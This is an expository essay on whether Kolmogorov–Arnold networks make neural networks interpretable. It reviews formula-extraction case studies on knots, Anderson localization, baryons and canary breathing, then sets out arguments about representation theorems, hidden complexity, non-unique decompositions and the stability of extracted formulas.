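Pruning sometimes leaves a smaller network than its designers would have built. Liu and colleagues expected the relativistic sum of two velocities, $(u+v)/(1+uv)$, to need five layers: two for the product $uv$, one for the reciprocal of $1+uv$, and two to multiply that by $u+v$. Pruning left a two-layer network with an error of 0.0012, about the same as the 0.0011 of the five-layer network they built by hand.

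Two layers can be enough because the formula for adding relativistic velocities, $(u+v)/(1+uv)$, also equals $\tanh(\operatorname{artanh}u+\operatorname{artanh}v)$. One layer can turn the velocities into $\operatorname{artanh}u$ and $\operatorname{artanh}v$, which physicists call rapidities, and add them. The next can turn the sum back into a velocity. Liu and colleagues print arctan instead of artanh, evidently by mistake. At $u=v=0.5$, the arctan version gives 0.73 instead of the correct 0.8.

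They suggest that someone who had never heard of rapidity could have discovered it from the network. That is possible, but they recognised the identity in hindsight and do not show that the learned curves match it. They also warn that such compact solutions may make interpretation "subtle", because the network represents information more compactly than people are used to. A five-layer network that follows the textbook formula might be easier to understand than a two-layer network that relies on an unfamiliar identity.

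### Knots

The same paper applies the procedure to a research problem in knot theory. In 2021 a team from DeepMind and several mathematicians, including Geordie Williamson, used an MLP to study knots, which in mathematics are closed loops in space. Mathematicians tell knots apart by invariants, properties that stay the same however one deforms the loop. The MLP predicted an invariant called the signature, which is an even whole number, from geometric invariants of the same knot.

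The team measured how strongly the MLP's output depended on each input. The output depended most on the real and imaginary parts of the meridional translation, $\mu_r$ and $\mu_i$, and the longitudinal translation, written here as $\ell$. The mathematicians then found that the signature is closely related to the "slope" $\ell\mu_r/(\mu_r^2+\mu_i^2)$ and proved a bound on how far the slope can be from twice the signature.

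Liu and colleagues trained a KAN with 17 invariants as inputs, a single hidden unit and 14 outputs, one for each possible signature. It predicted 81.6 percent of the test signatures correctly with about 200 parameters. DeepMind's MLP had reached 78.0 percent with about 300,000. Scientific American's *An Alternative to Conventional Neural Networks* presented this as the same result with less effort. But Liu and colleagues add in a later version of their paper that a group at Georgia Tech reached 80 percent using an MLP with only 60 parameters. The problem evidently needs very few parameters, so the comparison with DeepMind's large network provides little evidence about the value of learned curves.

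The same three inputs stood out as important in the KAN's plot, and a network that used only those three reached 78.2 percent accuracy. Unlike the MLP, the KAN relied mostly on $\mu_r$ rather than $\mu_i$. A follow-up test supported this ranking, since $\mu_r$ alone gave 65.0 percent accuracy and $\mu_i$ alone 43.8 percent. Quanta Magazine's *Novel Architecture Makes Neural Networks More Understandable* quotes Ziming Liu as saying that MLPs "can't do at all" what the KAN did in showing how the signature relates to the other invariants. This is too strong, because the 2021 team had identified the same three inputs with an MLP, although they needed a separate analysis.

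Getting a formula was harder. Liu and colleagues tried several networks with the three inputs:

| Source of the formula | Test accuracy |
|---|---|
| Mathematicians' slope | 83.1% |
| $[3,1]$ KAN | 62.6% |
| $[3,1,1]$ KAN | 71.9% |
| $[3,2,1]$ KAN | 84.0% |
| $[3,2,1]$ KAN, refitted as a ratio of polynomials | 82.8% |
| Two $[3,1]$ KANs, one divided by the other | 77.8% |

The most accurate formula nests exponentials inside exponentials, along with a sine, a tangent and an arctangent, and it would be hard to learn anything about knots from it. The refitted one is much closer to the slope. Scaled to have the same numerator, it reads

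$$\frac{\ell\mu_r}{1.27\,\mu_r^2+0.74\,\mu_i^2+0.65\,\mu_i}$$

But Liu and colleagues got this result by assuming that the answer was a ratio of polynomials, and they already knew that the mathematicians' formula was one. They also chose to divide one KAN by another, which gave a somewhat less accurate formula without $\mu_i$.

They then looked for relations without choosing an invariant to predict. They made fake knots by shuffling each invariant's values among the real ones, and trained $[18,1,1]$ networks to tell real from fake. They fixed the last curve as a narrow peak at zero, so a network could recognise real knots only by finding curves $g_i$ with

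$$\sum_{i=1}^{18}g_i(x_i)\approx0$$

Liu and colleagues trained 200 networks, which fell into three groups. The first group recovered the dependence of the signature on $\mu_r$ and $\ell$. The second had three logarithmic curves, which together express the definition of the cusp volume as $\mu_r\ell$. The third pointed to a known inequality between two lengths. They conclude that the results are probably reliable but that they had "not discovered anything new yet".

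### Anderson localization

The physics example is Anderson localization, in which disorder in a material traps the quantum waves of its electrons. In some simplified models, the material is a chain of atoms with a pattern that never exactly repeats, and a boundary called the mobility edge separates trapped states from states that spread along the chain. Liu and colleagues computed the states of three such models numerically and trained KANs to classify them as trapped or spreading. Physicists already had an exact formula for the mobility edge in each model.

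For the simplest model, the user fixed every curve except one in advance, so the network only had to learn how the boundary depends on energy. The next model has the mobility edge

$$\alpha E+2v-2=0$$

where $E$ is the energy, $v$ the strength of the pattern and $\alpha$ a number that controls its shape. Alice, the hypothetical user, chose a $[4,2,1,1]$ network. Its plot correctly showed that the fourth input, the pattern's starting point, made no difference. Most of the other curves looked straight or parabolic, so she allowed only linear and quadratic functions. The software then returned a formula that classified 99.0 percent of the states correctly. Scaled so that the coefficient of $\alpha E$ is 1, it reads

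$$\alpha E+2.14v-2.59+0.17\alpha^2+0.07E^2+0.04\alpha+0.03E=0$$

Liu and colleagues suggest that Alice could drop the small terms and round the coefficients. Without the last four terms, she gets $\alpha E+2.14v-2.59=0$. This has the right form, but its constant is off by almost a third.

The third model was harder. Its mobility edge is $E+e^p-v\cosh p=0$, where $p$ controls how quickly the coupling between atoms weakens with distance. A $[4,2,1,1]$ network trained from scratch reached only about 75 percent accuracy. A wider network reached 98.4 percent, and still reached 97.7 percent after Alice pruned it to $[4,2,1,1]$, so it helped to start with more units than the final network needed.

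Naming the curves automatically gave a long formula with nested sines and arctangents that was 97.1 percent accurate. Alice shortened it by choosing functions herself. Her guess that $p$ enters through a hyperbolic cosine gave about 97 percent accuracy, and using only linear and quadratic functions gave 95.4 percent. None of these formulas matches the exact one. The plots helped her decide what to try, but each simplification was a guess, and the people who wrote Alice's part knew the answer.

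### Multiplication units and compiled formulas

*KAN 2.0* (Liu et al., 2024) lets users include units that multiply their inputs. The original KANs had to build multiplication out of squares, which readers may not recognise in a plot. After training on $xy$, a network needed only one multiplication unit, and all its curves were straight lines.

A user can also build a known formula into a network. The software's "kanpiler" breaks the formula into its operations and builds a KAN that computes it exactly. The user can then add units and train the network on data to correct the formula. The kanpiler converted all 120 equations in a collection from Feynman's textbooks.

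*KAN 2.0* uses a network of curves to look for the law relating a material's internal stress to its deformation. The network started from the linear law that holds for small deformations. For one stress component, training barely improved the network until the user added the determinant of the deformation matrix as an input, and the software then recovered the exact law. For another, starting from the linear law led to a wrong formula with an error of 0.007, while a network with a random start found the right formula, with an error of about $6\times10^{-9}$. Prior knowledge can therefore help or hurt. In this test, the user could tell which only because the data had no noise and one formula fitted almost perfectly.

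*KAN 2.0* also changed the score used for pruning. The original score, a curve's size, can be misleading. A constant curve with the value 1 has size 1 but carries no information about its input, and a large curve may feed into a part of the network that has no effect on the output. *KAN 2.0* instead measures how much each curve's values vary, then works backwards from the output to find how much of that variation affects it. On the target $(x_1^2+x_2^2)^2+(x_3^2+x_4^2)^2$, the old score ranked $x_3$ and $x_4$ above $x_1$ and $x_2$, but the new one correctly rated all four as equally important.

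A formula is also no longer the only kind of explanation available. A user may only want to know which inputs matter, or whether they act separately. If $f(x,y)=g(x)+h(y)$, for example, the slope in $x$ does not depend on $y$, so the mixed derivative $\partial^2f/\partial x\,\partial y$ is zero. The software tests for this and for more general structures. These tests gave the right answer on two simple target functions for MLPs as well as KANs, so this kind of explanation does not require learned curves.

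Even a good fit may not identify the function a curve represents. When a network learned the kinetic energy of a relativistic particle, the software rated $x^{1/2}$ slightly above the correct $x^{-1/2}$. The user had to know that the energy grows without limit as the particle approaches the speed of light, which rules out $x^{1/2}$.

### Formulas that made testable predictions

Most of these examples recover an answer that the researchers already had. A formula is more useful if it predicts something outside the data used to find it. He, Chen and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Discovering the Gell-Mann-Okubo Formula with Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks* on baryons, particles made of three quarks. One family of baryons has masses of 1232, 1385, 1533 and 1672 MeV, which rise by roughly 150 MeV each time a quantum number called hypercharge, $Y$, falls by one. The researchers left out the heaviest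 particle, the omega-minus, and sampled the other masses within their experimental uncertainties. The KAN gave a straight line that they report predicted the missing mass accurately.

This is a real but easy check. A straight-line fit to the three remaining masses gives 1684 MeV for the omega-minus, less than one percent too high, and physicists have known the rule since the 1960s.

He and colleagues also extracted a longer formula that uses a second quantum number, isospin $I$. In this family $Y$ always equals $2I-2$, so one can replace terms in $Y$ with terms in $I$ without changing any of the four masses. When they rearranged the formula by hand to resemble the known one, the coefficient of $Y^2$ changed from $-8.67$ to $-90.51$. Both versions fit equally well, so a physicist can't learn anything about the particles from either coefficient.

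A study of breathing canaries came closer to a discovery. Szereszewski, Fainstein and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring hidden forcing in a biological oscillator using Kolmogorov-Arnold networks*, measured the pressure $p$ in the birds' air sacs. They averaged four breaths, smoothed the result and trained a KAN to predict the second derivative of the pressure from $p$ and its first derivative. The extracted equation combines linear, squared and cubed terms. According to an earlier mechanical model,

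$$\ddot p+\gamma\dot p+\omega_0^2\,p=G(t)$$

where the dots stand for time derivatives and $G$ is proportional to the rate of change of the muscles' force. Szereszewski and colleagues took the linear terms from this earlier work, treated the rest of the equation as $G$, and integrated it to get the force.

The predicted muscle activity had two bursts in each breath, although the pressure curve suggests a simpler cycle. The researchers then placed electrodes in the abdominal muscles of canaries and recorded strong activity at the start of each exhalation and again near its end. These recordings, which were not used in training, agreed with the prediction.

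It is less clear how much the KAN contributed. Once $\gamma$ and $\omega_0$ are known, anyone can calculate $G$ by putting the measured pressure and its derivatives into the left-hand side of the model. The KAN provided a compact equation for the same quantity, but the two bursts could probably have been found without it.

### What proponents claim

None of these results relies on the Kolmogorov–Arnold theorem to make a network understandable. The proponents' strongest argument is that people can understand a KAN if pruning has left only a few curves, the curves are smooth enough to recognise, and a scientist can test guesses about them one at a time. Liu and colleagues recommend KANs for small scientific problems where interpretability or accuracy matters and slow training is acceptable.

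Liu and colleagues have some evidence that the placement of the curves matters. They also trained networks with ordinary weights on the connections and a learned curve inside each unit, and these were much harder to interpret on the same simple examples. They suspect that the weights leave too much freedom, so that the curves can take many different shapes.

Liu and colleagues also compare KANs with symbolic regression, a family of methods that search for a formula directly. In their view, these methods tend either to succeed or to fail without producing anything useful to inspect, whereas a KAN's curves can be inspected even when no formula fits. When they trained a KAN on $\exp(J_0(20x)+y^2)$, where $J_0(20x)$ is a rapidly oscillating Bessel function, the oscillations appeared in one of its plots. A physicist might recognise them even if the software had no Bessel function on its list of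 candidate functions. Scientists in different fields also disagree about which functions are simple, so Liu and colleagues would rather let the user decide than build a definition into the search.

Max Tegmark, one of the designers of KANs, described the goal to Quanta Magazine as "a formula you can write down on a T-shirt". Brice Ménard, a physicist at Johns Hopkins University, told the magazine that KANs are good at finding simple equations where they exist, but probably only for problems with very few variables. Tegmark agreed but did not see this as a drawback, since almost all famous scientific formulas can be written with functions of one or two variables. *KAN 2.0* acknowledges that as a network grows, it becomes harder to work out what its curves do together, even if a person can read each one.

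## The case that the form alone explains nothing

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how the internal workings of trained networks produce their outputs. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, describes the structure of KANs as "explicitly compositional and thus more interpretable". KANs are compositional by construction, but it is disputed whether this makes them more interpretable. If the compositional form were enough to make a network understandable, the Kolmogorov–Arnold theorem would guarantee an understandable network for every continuous function.

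The survey is more cautious overall than this phrase suggests. Barez and colleagues note that people can plot a KAN's curves and fit formulas to them, but that nobody has convincingly demonstrated KANs at the scale of large language models. They treat interpretability as a matter of degree and do not expect such designs to make a network's computation completely or immediately understandable. Four arguments count against the stronger inference that the form alone explains what a network computes.

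### A form that every network has

The theorem shows that every continuous function on a cube can be written in the Kolmogorov–Arnold form. A trained MLP with a continuous activation function computes a continuous function, so its output can be written in this form whether or not anyone understands the network. Because opaque and understandable networks share this property, it cannot be evidence that a particular network is understandable.

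Consider a network that reads the 784 pixels of an image and returns a score for the digit 7. The theorem guarantees that this score can be written exactly with 1,569 outer functions and about 1.23 million inner ones. The same inner functions would work for any other continuous function of 784 inputs. Writing the score in this form does not explain how the network recognises a 7.

The deeper form of KANs, which *Necessary and sufficient conditions for universality of Kolmogorov-Arnold networks* (2026) describes as an iteration of the theorem's construction, is no more selective, because the method of Schoots and colleagues translates every feedforward network, whatever its activation function, into a KAN with the same number of layers. The translation can be done without understanding the network, and it doesn't explain how the network works. For a ReLU network, it adds four parameters per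 hidden unit and four more at the end, so translating a digit network with two hidden layers of 128 units and one output adds 1,028 parameters to the original 117,121.

Defenders of KANs can reply that they never relied on the form alone. Training fits a KAN's smooth curves to one task. Vitushkin and Henkin showed that no fixed, finite set of continuously differentiable inner sums works for every target. A network of such curves therefore has to adapt its inner functions to the target, so plots of those functions can carry information about it.

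The smooth version of the form also excludes many functions. Liu, Chatzi and Lai (2025), in *On the Rate of Convergence of Kolmogorov-Arnold Network Regression Estimators*, study targets that consist of a fixed number of units whose curves have $r$ derivatives of limited size. With $n$ examples, the best achievable average squared error shrinks like $n^{-2r/(2r+1)}$, apart from a possible logarithmic factor. Stone's rate for all functions of $d$ inputs with $r$ derivatives is $n^{-2r/(2r+d)}$. With two derivatives and ten inputs, reducing the error tenfold takes about 18 times as many examples in the restricted class and about 3,200 times as many in the full class. The restricted class must therefore be far smaller. Liu, Chatzi and Lai stress that the advantage comes from the assumption about the target, not from the architecture.

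This is a good reply, but it assumes smoothness, which the theorem does not guarantee. Mathematical smoothness also guarantees little. A cubic spline on 1,000 intervals has continuous slope and curvature but can still change direction hundreds of times.

### Complexity inside a single curve

People find one-variable functions easy to understand mainly because the familiar ones are simple, but others can be very complicated. Ismailov describes an activation function that contains one polynomial after another and lets an MLP of fixed size approximate any continuous target. Vitaly Maiorov and Allan Pinkus first proved in 1999 that such a function exists. *Approximation theory of the MLP model in neural networks* (Pinkus, 1999) explains that the function can be smooth, strictly increasing and S-shaped, like an ordinary sigmoid.

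In *Approximation capability of two hidden layer feedforward neural networks with fixed weights*, Guliyev and Ismailov (2021) construct a version of the activation function $\sigma$ that a computer can evaluate. Their list contains only polynomials with a leading coefficient of 1 and starts with $1$, $x^2$, $x$, $x^2-x$, $x^2-1$ and $x^3$. They shrink and shift each polynomial so that the curve stays just below 1, and they connect the stretches that hold the polynomials with smooth pieces.

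They print values of $\sigma$ for stretches of length 3. Here are four of the stretches, with the values at their ends and at the two points in between:

| Stretch | Values of $\sigma$ | Polynomial |
|---|---|---|
| 9 to 12 | 0.90650, 0.91169, 0.92728, 0.95325 | $x^2$ |
| 15 to 18 | 0.91549, 0.92958, 0.94366, 0.95775 | $x$ |
| 21 to 24 | 0.94074, 0.93635, 0.93635, 0.94074 | $x^2-x$ |
| 33 to 36 | 0.92771, 0.92905, 0.93842, 0.96385 | $x^3$ |

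Subtracting 0.9065 from the values in the first row and dividing by 0.04675 gives 0, 0.111, 0.444 and 1, which are the squares of 0, ⅓, ⅔ and 1. A single unit can therefore square any number between 0 and 1:

$$x^2=\frac{\sigma(3x+9)-0.9065}{0.04675}$$

Replacing the 9 with 33, and adjusting the other two constants, gives $x^3$ instead.

Guliyev and Ismailov put shifted pieces of $\sigma$ into Kolmogorov's formula and add one unit for a leftover constant. For $d$ inputs, they count $d$ units in the first hidden layer and $2d+2$ in the second, or $3d+2$ in total. Maiorov and Pinkus needed $9d+3$ by Ismailov's count. With two inputs, Guliyev and Ismailov need 8 units, while Maiorov and Pinkus needed 21.

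The total of $3d+2$ depends on an unusual way of counting units. In the formula, the shift applied to each input differs between the $2d+1$ terms. In a standard MLP, a unit sends the same number to every unit in the next layer, so the first layer would need $d(2d+1)$ units. With two inputs, the network then needs 16 hidden units instead of 8, but this number still does not depend on the target or the accuracy.

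It would be hard to tell from a plot what $\sigma$ contains. The printed values for inputs from 9 to 49 all lie between 0.90 and 0.97, so the curve looks like a sigmoid with slight ripples, and a parameter in the construction can make the ripples as small as one likes.

The constant that selects the stretch encodes the complexity of the target. The stretch for $x^2+x$ starts at 45, the one for $x^2+\tfrac12x$ at 189, and the one for $x^2+\tfrac14x$ at 786,429. For $x^2+\tfrac1{10}x$, the starting point is about $2\times10^{309}$, which is too large for the standard number format in scientific computing and takes more than a thousand binary digits to write down. Restricting a network to few units, few parameters and one kind of curve therefore doesn't limit how complicated its function can be.

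Nobody trains networks with this activation function. Pinkus calls it "rather pathological" and does not recommend using it. He and Maiorov wanted to show that, with two hidden layers, no lower limit on the error holds for every activation function.

Penalising complexity during training could keep such curves out of a network. The standard KAN penalties do not do this, because they depend only on the average size of each curve. On the interval from 0 to 1, $\sin(2\pi x)$ and $\sin(200\pi x)$ have the same average size, about 0.64, although the first has one wave and the second has a hundred. A penalty on squared curvature would be a hundred million times larger for the second.

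Such a penalty must also account for scale. Dividing a unit's inner curves by 10 and compressing its outer curve horizontally to match leaves the network's output unchanged, but it makes the inner curves flatter and the outer one more sharply bent. Liu, Chatzi and Lai avoid this problem in their limit on the outer functions by multiplying the $r$th derivative by the $r$th power of the length of the interval on which the function acts. Stretching or compressing the curve horizontally doesn't change this product.

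A coarse grid is a simpler safeguard. A cubic spline on five intervals has only eight coefficients, too few to encode a list of polynomials. The lower bound by Ni and colleagues also implies that a spline KAN with a fixed shape and grid cannot approximate every smooth function to arbitrary accuracy. The argument from hidden complexity is therefore weak against small KANs with coarse grids.

It has more force against the formulas that people extract from KANs, because a function with a familiar name is not necessarily harmless. *Elementary superexpressive activations* (2021) proves that a fixed-size network whose only activation functions are sine and arcsine can approximate every continuous function to any accuracy. The construction uses a zigzag,

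$$\theta(z)=\frac1\pi\arcsin(\sin \pi z)$$

which runs back and forth between $-\tfrac12$ and $\tfrac12$. The network divides the range of the input into numbered cells and assigns the value $\theta(s\sin(wn))$ to cell $n$, up to a scale factor. With $w=1$ and $s=14.57$, the first two cells get 0.26 and $-0.25$. Changing $s$ to 39.7 gives $-0.41$ and 0.10 instead. For any list of values between $-\tfrac12$ and $\tfrac12$, however long, some choice of $w$ and $s$ comes as close to the whole list as one likes.

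A formula of fixed length, built from elementary functions, can approximate any continuous function if its constants have enough digits. The paper also shows that most activation functions in practical use lack this property unless they involve periodic functions. But the software for extracting formulas from KANs includes sines, so anyone who extracts a short formula with nested sines should check how large its constants are and how many of their digits matter.

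### Understandable parts and an opaque whole

Limiting the complexity of each curve means the network needs more curves or more layers to approximate a complicated target, and a person then has to understand how they work together.

John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, argues that interpretability is not composable. He understands how a transistor works well enough for basic digital circuits, and he knows how to combine transistors into a processor and memory. He can write machine code for that processor, a compiler for a language such as Python, and a Python program that trains a neural network. He therefore understands the pieces a trained network is built from and how they connect, but he still does not really understand what goes on inside the network.

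One such case refutes the general rule that a system is understandable if its parts and connections are, and the step from readable curves to a readable network depends on that rule. Wentworth adds that the problem gets worse as the number of pieces grows. If someone explains thousands of small parts of a network separately, working out how the explanations combine becomes the central problem.

The same thing can happen in a KAN with very few curves. One example is a network with one input, one unit in each layer and the same parabola, $4x(1-x)$, on every connection. A cubic spline can represent this curve exactly, and anyone can read its plot. With two layers, the output has two humps. Each further layer doubles the number, so ten layers produce 512. In the ten-layer network, an input of 0.300 gives an output of 0.043, while 0.301 gives 0.620. Nobody could predict these outputs by looking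 at the ten identical plots, although one could calculate them step by step.

That example is deep, and Wentworth's has an enormous number of parts, so neither shows that people cannot follow a small, shallow network. In the $[2,1,1]$ network for $\exp(\sin(\pi x)+y^2)$, a reader can work out the output from the plots. At $x=0.5$ and $y=0$, the inner curves give 1 and 0, and the outer curve turns their sum into about 2.7. The plots also show that the output rises as $y$ moves away from zero in either direction. Defenders of KANs can therefore say that readable curves help when a network has few curves and few layers, which is what pruning is meant to produce.

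Some evidence from ordinary networks supports this reply. Barez and colleagues describe work by Gao and colleagues on transformers, the type of network used for language models. During training, Gao and colleagues repeatedly set all but the largest weights to zero, in some cases leaving fewer than 1 percent nonzero. Each unit then received input from far fewer others, and much smaller parts of the network were responsible for particular tasks. The researchers tested these parts by replacing activations with their averages, and found them both necessary and sufficient for the tasks.

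The sparser networks generally performed worse, although larger ones offered a better trade-off between performance and readability. The sparse networks also took much more computation to train than ordinary transformers, and keeping them readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights remains difficult. None of them used learned curves on their connections, so these results are evidence for the value of sparsity. KANs would benefit from it only to the extent that they can be made equally sparse.

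A network can also learn to get around a rule meant to make its parts easier to interpret. Barez and colleagues give the example of SoLU, an activation function that makes strongly active units suppress the others in their layer. With SoLU, more units responded to a single recognisable concept. But the suppressed units still carried mixtures of other features at low strength, and a later rescaling step could amplify those mixtures again. A network of simple-looking curves might likewise carry important information in small differences between the curves, which a person looking at the plots would easily miss.

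Barez and colleagues accept that features, whether researchers extract them from a network or build them into it, remain units of analysis and do not fully explain the network's mechanism. A full explanation also has to cover how the features interact.

### Many decompositions of one function

Even when a person can follow every curve, the curves may be only one of many sets that produce the same outputs. The explanation then depends partly on which set training happened to find. Multiplication of positive numbers shows how different the possibilities can be. The table gives three ways to compute $0.3\times0.5$, and what happens to the output if someone raises the first hidden sum by 0.1:

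| Formula for $xy$ | Hidden sums | Output | Output after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\frac{(x+y)^2-(x-y)^2}{4}$ | $x+y=0.8$ and $x-y=-0.2$ | 0.15 | 0.193 |
| $\frac{(x+y)^2-x^2-y^2}{2}$ | $x+y=0.8$ and $x^2+y^2=0.34$ | 0.15 | 0.235 |
| $e^{\log x+\log y}$ | $\log x+\log y=-1.90$ | 0.15 | 0.166 |

A network that uses the first formula compares the sum of the inputs with their difference. One that uses the second squares the sum and subtracts what each input contributes alone. One that uses the third adds logarithms, as a slide rule does. All three give the same output for all positive inputs, but the last column shows that their internal computations differ.

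Some differences between two sets of curves don't matter. Adding a constant to an inner curve and shifting the outer curve to compensate doesn't change the curves' shapes or any reasonable explanation. Neither does multiplying all of a unit's inner curves by 2 and stretching its outer curve to match, or renumbering the hidden units.

Liu, Chatzi and Lai show that requiring every curve to average zero rules out the shifts but not the rescalings, including multiplication by $-1$, which turns every inner curve of a unit upside down. They conclude that a KAN's fit can converge to the target as the data increase while its curves do not converge. In their simplest example, the curves keep changing sign. These sign changes are harmless, because one can fix the scale and sign by convention before comparing two networks.

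Other kinds of freedom do change the explanation. If a hidden unit has only one input, it applies its inner curve and then its outer curve, and infinitely many pairs of curves give the same result. For $x$ between 0 and 1, a unit that computes $x^6$ might square its input and then cube the result, or cube it and then square. More generally, one can apply any strictly increasing continuous function to the inner curve and undo it in the outer one. The two curves therefore have no separate meaning in single-input units, which pruning can easily produce.

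When two units have straight lines as outer functions, a change to one unit's inner curve can also cancel a change to the other's. One unit might apply $x+\sin(50x)$ and the other $x-\sin(50x)$. Both plots show rapid oscillations, but their sum is $2x$. The size penalties discourage large cancelling terms, so this case is less worrying in practice.

Liu, Chatzi and Lai also prove a positive result for a network with one hidden unit. Suppose all its curves are continuous, at least two of its inner curves are not constant, and its outer curve always rises or always falls. Then any other network of the same kind that computes the same function has the same curves, up to shifts and a common rescaling. Requiring the inner curves to average zero and fixing their total size leaves only the overall sign free.

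The reason is easiest to see with two inputs. Since the outer curves never turn back, the hidden sum of one network determines that of the other through some continuous function $h$. If $a$ and $b$ are the values of the first network's inner curves, then

$$h(a+b)=\alpha(a)+\beta(b)$$

for some functions $\alpha$ and $\beta$. Raising $a$ by a given amount changes the right-hand side by an amount that does not depend on $b$. So $h$ changes equally over equal steps, wherever they start, and a continuous function with this property is a straight line.

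This result implies that the inner functions in some of the earlier examples are unique up to scaling and added constants. For inputs between 0.1 and 1, say, every network of this kind that multiplies must use multiples of $\log x$ and $\log y$, plus constants. The sine and parabola in the network for $\exp(\sin(\pi x)+y^2)$ are also unique in this sense, as are the rapidities in the formula for adding relativistic velocities. For that formula, a network with one hidden unit and a steadily rising outer curve could not have learned essentially different functions. But the pruned network that Liu, Wang and colleagues reported had two hidden units, so the theorem does not apply to it.

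With two or more units, uniqueness can fail even when all the curves are simple. For any positive numbers $a$ and $b$,

$$xy=\frac{(ax+by)^2-(ax-by)^2}{4ab}$$

One network might therefore compute $x+y$ in its first hidden unit, and another might compute $x+2y$. Every inner curve is a straight line in both networks, and every outer curve is a parabola. Yet the hidden values mean different things, and rescaling whole units cannot turn one network into the other. Liu, Chatzi and Lai say that a uniqueness theorem for several units would have to exclude linear relations among the hidden sums, but leave this problem open. The exclusion is needed in this example because $x+2y$ is a linear combination of $x+y$ and $x-y$.

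How much the lack of uniqueness matters depends on what the explanation is for. Someone who wants to know how a trained network computes its output can study that network's curves and ignore the alternatives. Their explanation can be faithful without being unique, and they can check it by changing a hidden value, as in the table.

A scientist who trains a KAN to learn about knots or particles needs more than a description of one network, because the explanation is supposed to describe the world. If a second training run on the same data could have produced $x+2y$ instead of $x+y$, neither sum warrants a physical interpretation. Penalties that favour fewer units and curves can narrow the choice, for example by favouring the one-unit formula for multiplication over the two-unit ones. But the outcome can then depend on the strength of the penalties and the random starting values, so only repeated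 training can show whether it is stable.

### A claim that needs evidence

Defenders of KANs can still make the more limited claim that people will understand a trained KAN better than an ordinary network that performs equally well, provided that the KAN has few curves and layers, its curves have few bends, and repeated training gives the same curves apart from shifts and rescalings. The four arguments do not rule this out. But the theorem cannot settle it, because the claim is about what training produces and what people can do with the result.

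Barez and colleagues propose ways to measure such things for interpretability methods in general. To test stability, researchers repeat the analysis with different random seeds and compare the results. To test whether a component causes a behaviour, they replace its activations and see how much of the behaviour disappears, then do the same to everything except that component. To test human understanding, they ask people to predict the network's behaviour on new inputs with and without the explanation. If people got 70 percent right with a KAN's plots and 55 percent without them, the plots would have improved their accuracy by 15 percentage points. The survey's section on KANs reports no such measurements, and its evidence that KANs are readable is that researchers have used them to rediscover known physical equations.

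## Whether the extracted formulas are stable and faithful

A formula extracted from a KAN may reflect the training run more than the data if a different random seed or a slightly stronger penalty would have produced a different formula. A stable formula can still be unfaithful, because replacing the learned curves with named functions changes the network.

Sovrano, Losavio and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Symbolic Regression for Robustness-Improved Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks*, trace the instability to the usual practice of fitting named functions to each learned curve separately. Several functions can fit the same curve on the range of the data. Between $-0.5$ and $0.5$, for example, $\tanh x$, $\arctan x$ and $0.707\sin(1.414x)$ stay within 0.005 of one another, but at $x=3$ they equal 0.995, 1.249 and $-0.63$. A tiny change in the learned curve can therefore change which function fits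 best. The search for the constants can also get stuck, so the right function may score badly on one run and well on the next.

Fitting each curve separately also fails to account for how the rest of the network changes an error. An error of 0.01 in an inner curve hardly matters where the outer curve is flat, but it becomes 0.5 where the outer curve has a slope of 50. The function that fits a curve best may therefore not be the one that causes the least error in the network's output. A wrong function also gives later curves inputs they were not trained on.

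### Choosing functions by their effect on the whole network

Sovrano and colleagues propose testing each candidate inside the network instead. Their greedy method works like this:

1. Train and prune an ordinary KAN.
2. Pick the most important curve that does not have a formula yet.
3. Put a candidate function in its place, train the whole network briefly, record the error on held-out data, and restore the network to its earlier state. Do this for every candidate.
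4. Keep the candidate that gave the lowest error.
5. Update the importance scores and return to step 2.

Testing 25 candidates for 100 training steps each takes 2,500 steps per curve, so twenty curves would take 50,000. Training the original network took about 1,000.

Gated matching pursuit, a variant that needs less computation, starts with a weighted mixture of all 25 functions on every connection. Training adjusts the weights, and the program gradually drops the lowest-weighted functions until five remain. It then picks the function with the highest weight and runs the greedy method on the remaining five as a check, which takes 500 steps per curve.

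The researchers compared these methods on ten equations from the Feynman collection, with up to 2,000 training examples each. They varied one setting at a time: the number of adding units (5 to 100), the penalty strength (0.0001 to 0.1) and the number of pruning cycles (1 to 5). They also repeated one reference setting with three random seeds. Some networks used splines and others used radial basis functions, which are bell-shaped bumps. These are the median squared errors on test data over the sweep, for six of the ten equations:

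| Equation | Separate fitting, splines | Separate fitting, radial | Greedy, splines | Greedy, radial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I.12.1 | 9.49 | 1.03 | 0.0331 | 0.0212 |
| I.13.4 | 69.4 | 9.59 | 0.643 | 1.02 |
| I.9.18 | 0.0992 | 0.00105 | 0.000248 | 0.000337 |
| I.12.4 | 0.000381 | 0.000327 | 0.000141 | 0.000147 |
| II.34.29a | 0.000217 | 0.0000305 | 0.000672 | 0.000487 |
| II.6.15a | 0.00258 | 0.00223 | 0.00237 | 0.00239 |

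Separate fitting had a median error of 9.49 on I.12.1, even though the equation is only a product of two variables, the friction coefficient and the normal force, and every network had two multiplication units.

The seeds matter most for I.13.4, the kinetic energy of a body moving in three dimensions. At the reference setting, separate fitting with splines had an average error of 1,310 and a standard deviation of 2,210. With only three runs, one must have had an error of nearly 3,900 and the other two errors below 100. The greedy method had an error of 0.735 ± 0.394.

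A greedy method had the lowest median on seven of the ten equations. On the other three (II.34.29a, II.6.15a and II.6.15b), separate fitting with radial basis functions did best, although none of the differences on II.6.15a was statistically significant. On II.34.29a, the greedy method with splines did about three times worse than separate fitting with splines. The gated variant had no successful runs on I.13.4 or I.9.18 at the reference setting. Sovrano and colleagues suspect that pruning removed good functions before the weights had settled.

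Two choices may have widened the gap. For separate fitting, the researchers switched off the optional preference for simpler functions because they thought it could favour a simple but wrong one. They also did not match the amount of computation across methods, so some of the improvement may come from extra training.

### Low error and the right formula

The test errors are better evidence of instability than of stability. If one run has an error of 3,900 and another an error below 100, they almost certainly found different formulas. But two runs with the same low error may also have found different formulas, since a function such as $xy$ can be written in several ways that use different internal computations.

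Sovrano and colleagues say that separate fitting often gave different functions after minor changes and that the greedy formulas were more consistent. This is a qualitative judgement, as they print no table of recovered formulas and do not measure how often two runs agreed. They suggest measures of agreement for future work, such as counting the functions that two formulas share.

Other methods can fit a function accurately without recovering its formula. *Func-JEPA* (2026) compares its own method with six others on 50 functions of one variable, with 64 samples of each. Operon, an established program for symbolic regression, fit 96 percent of the functions to within a small error threshold. But none of the six other methods, including Operon, found the exact formula for more than 6 percent.

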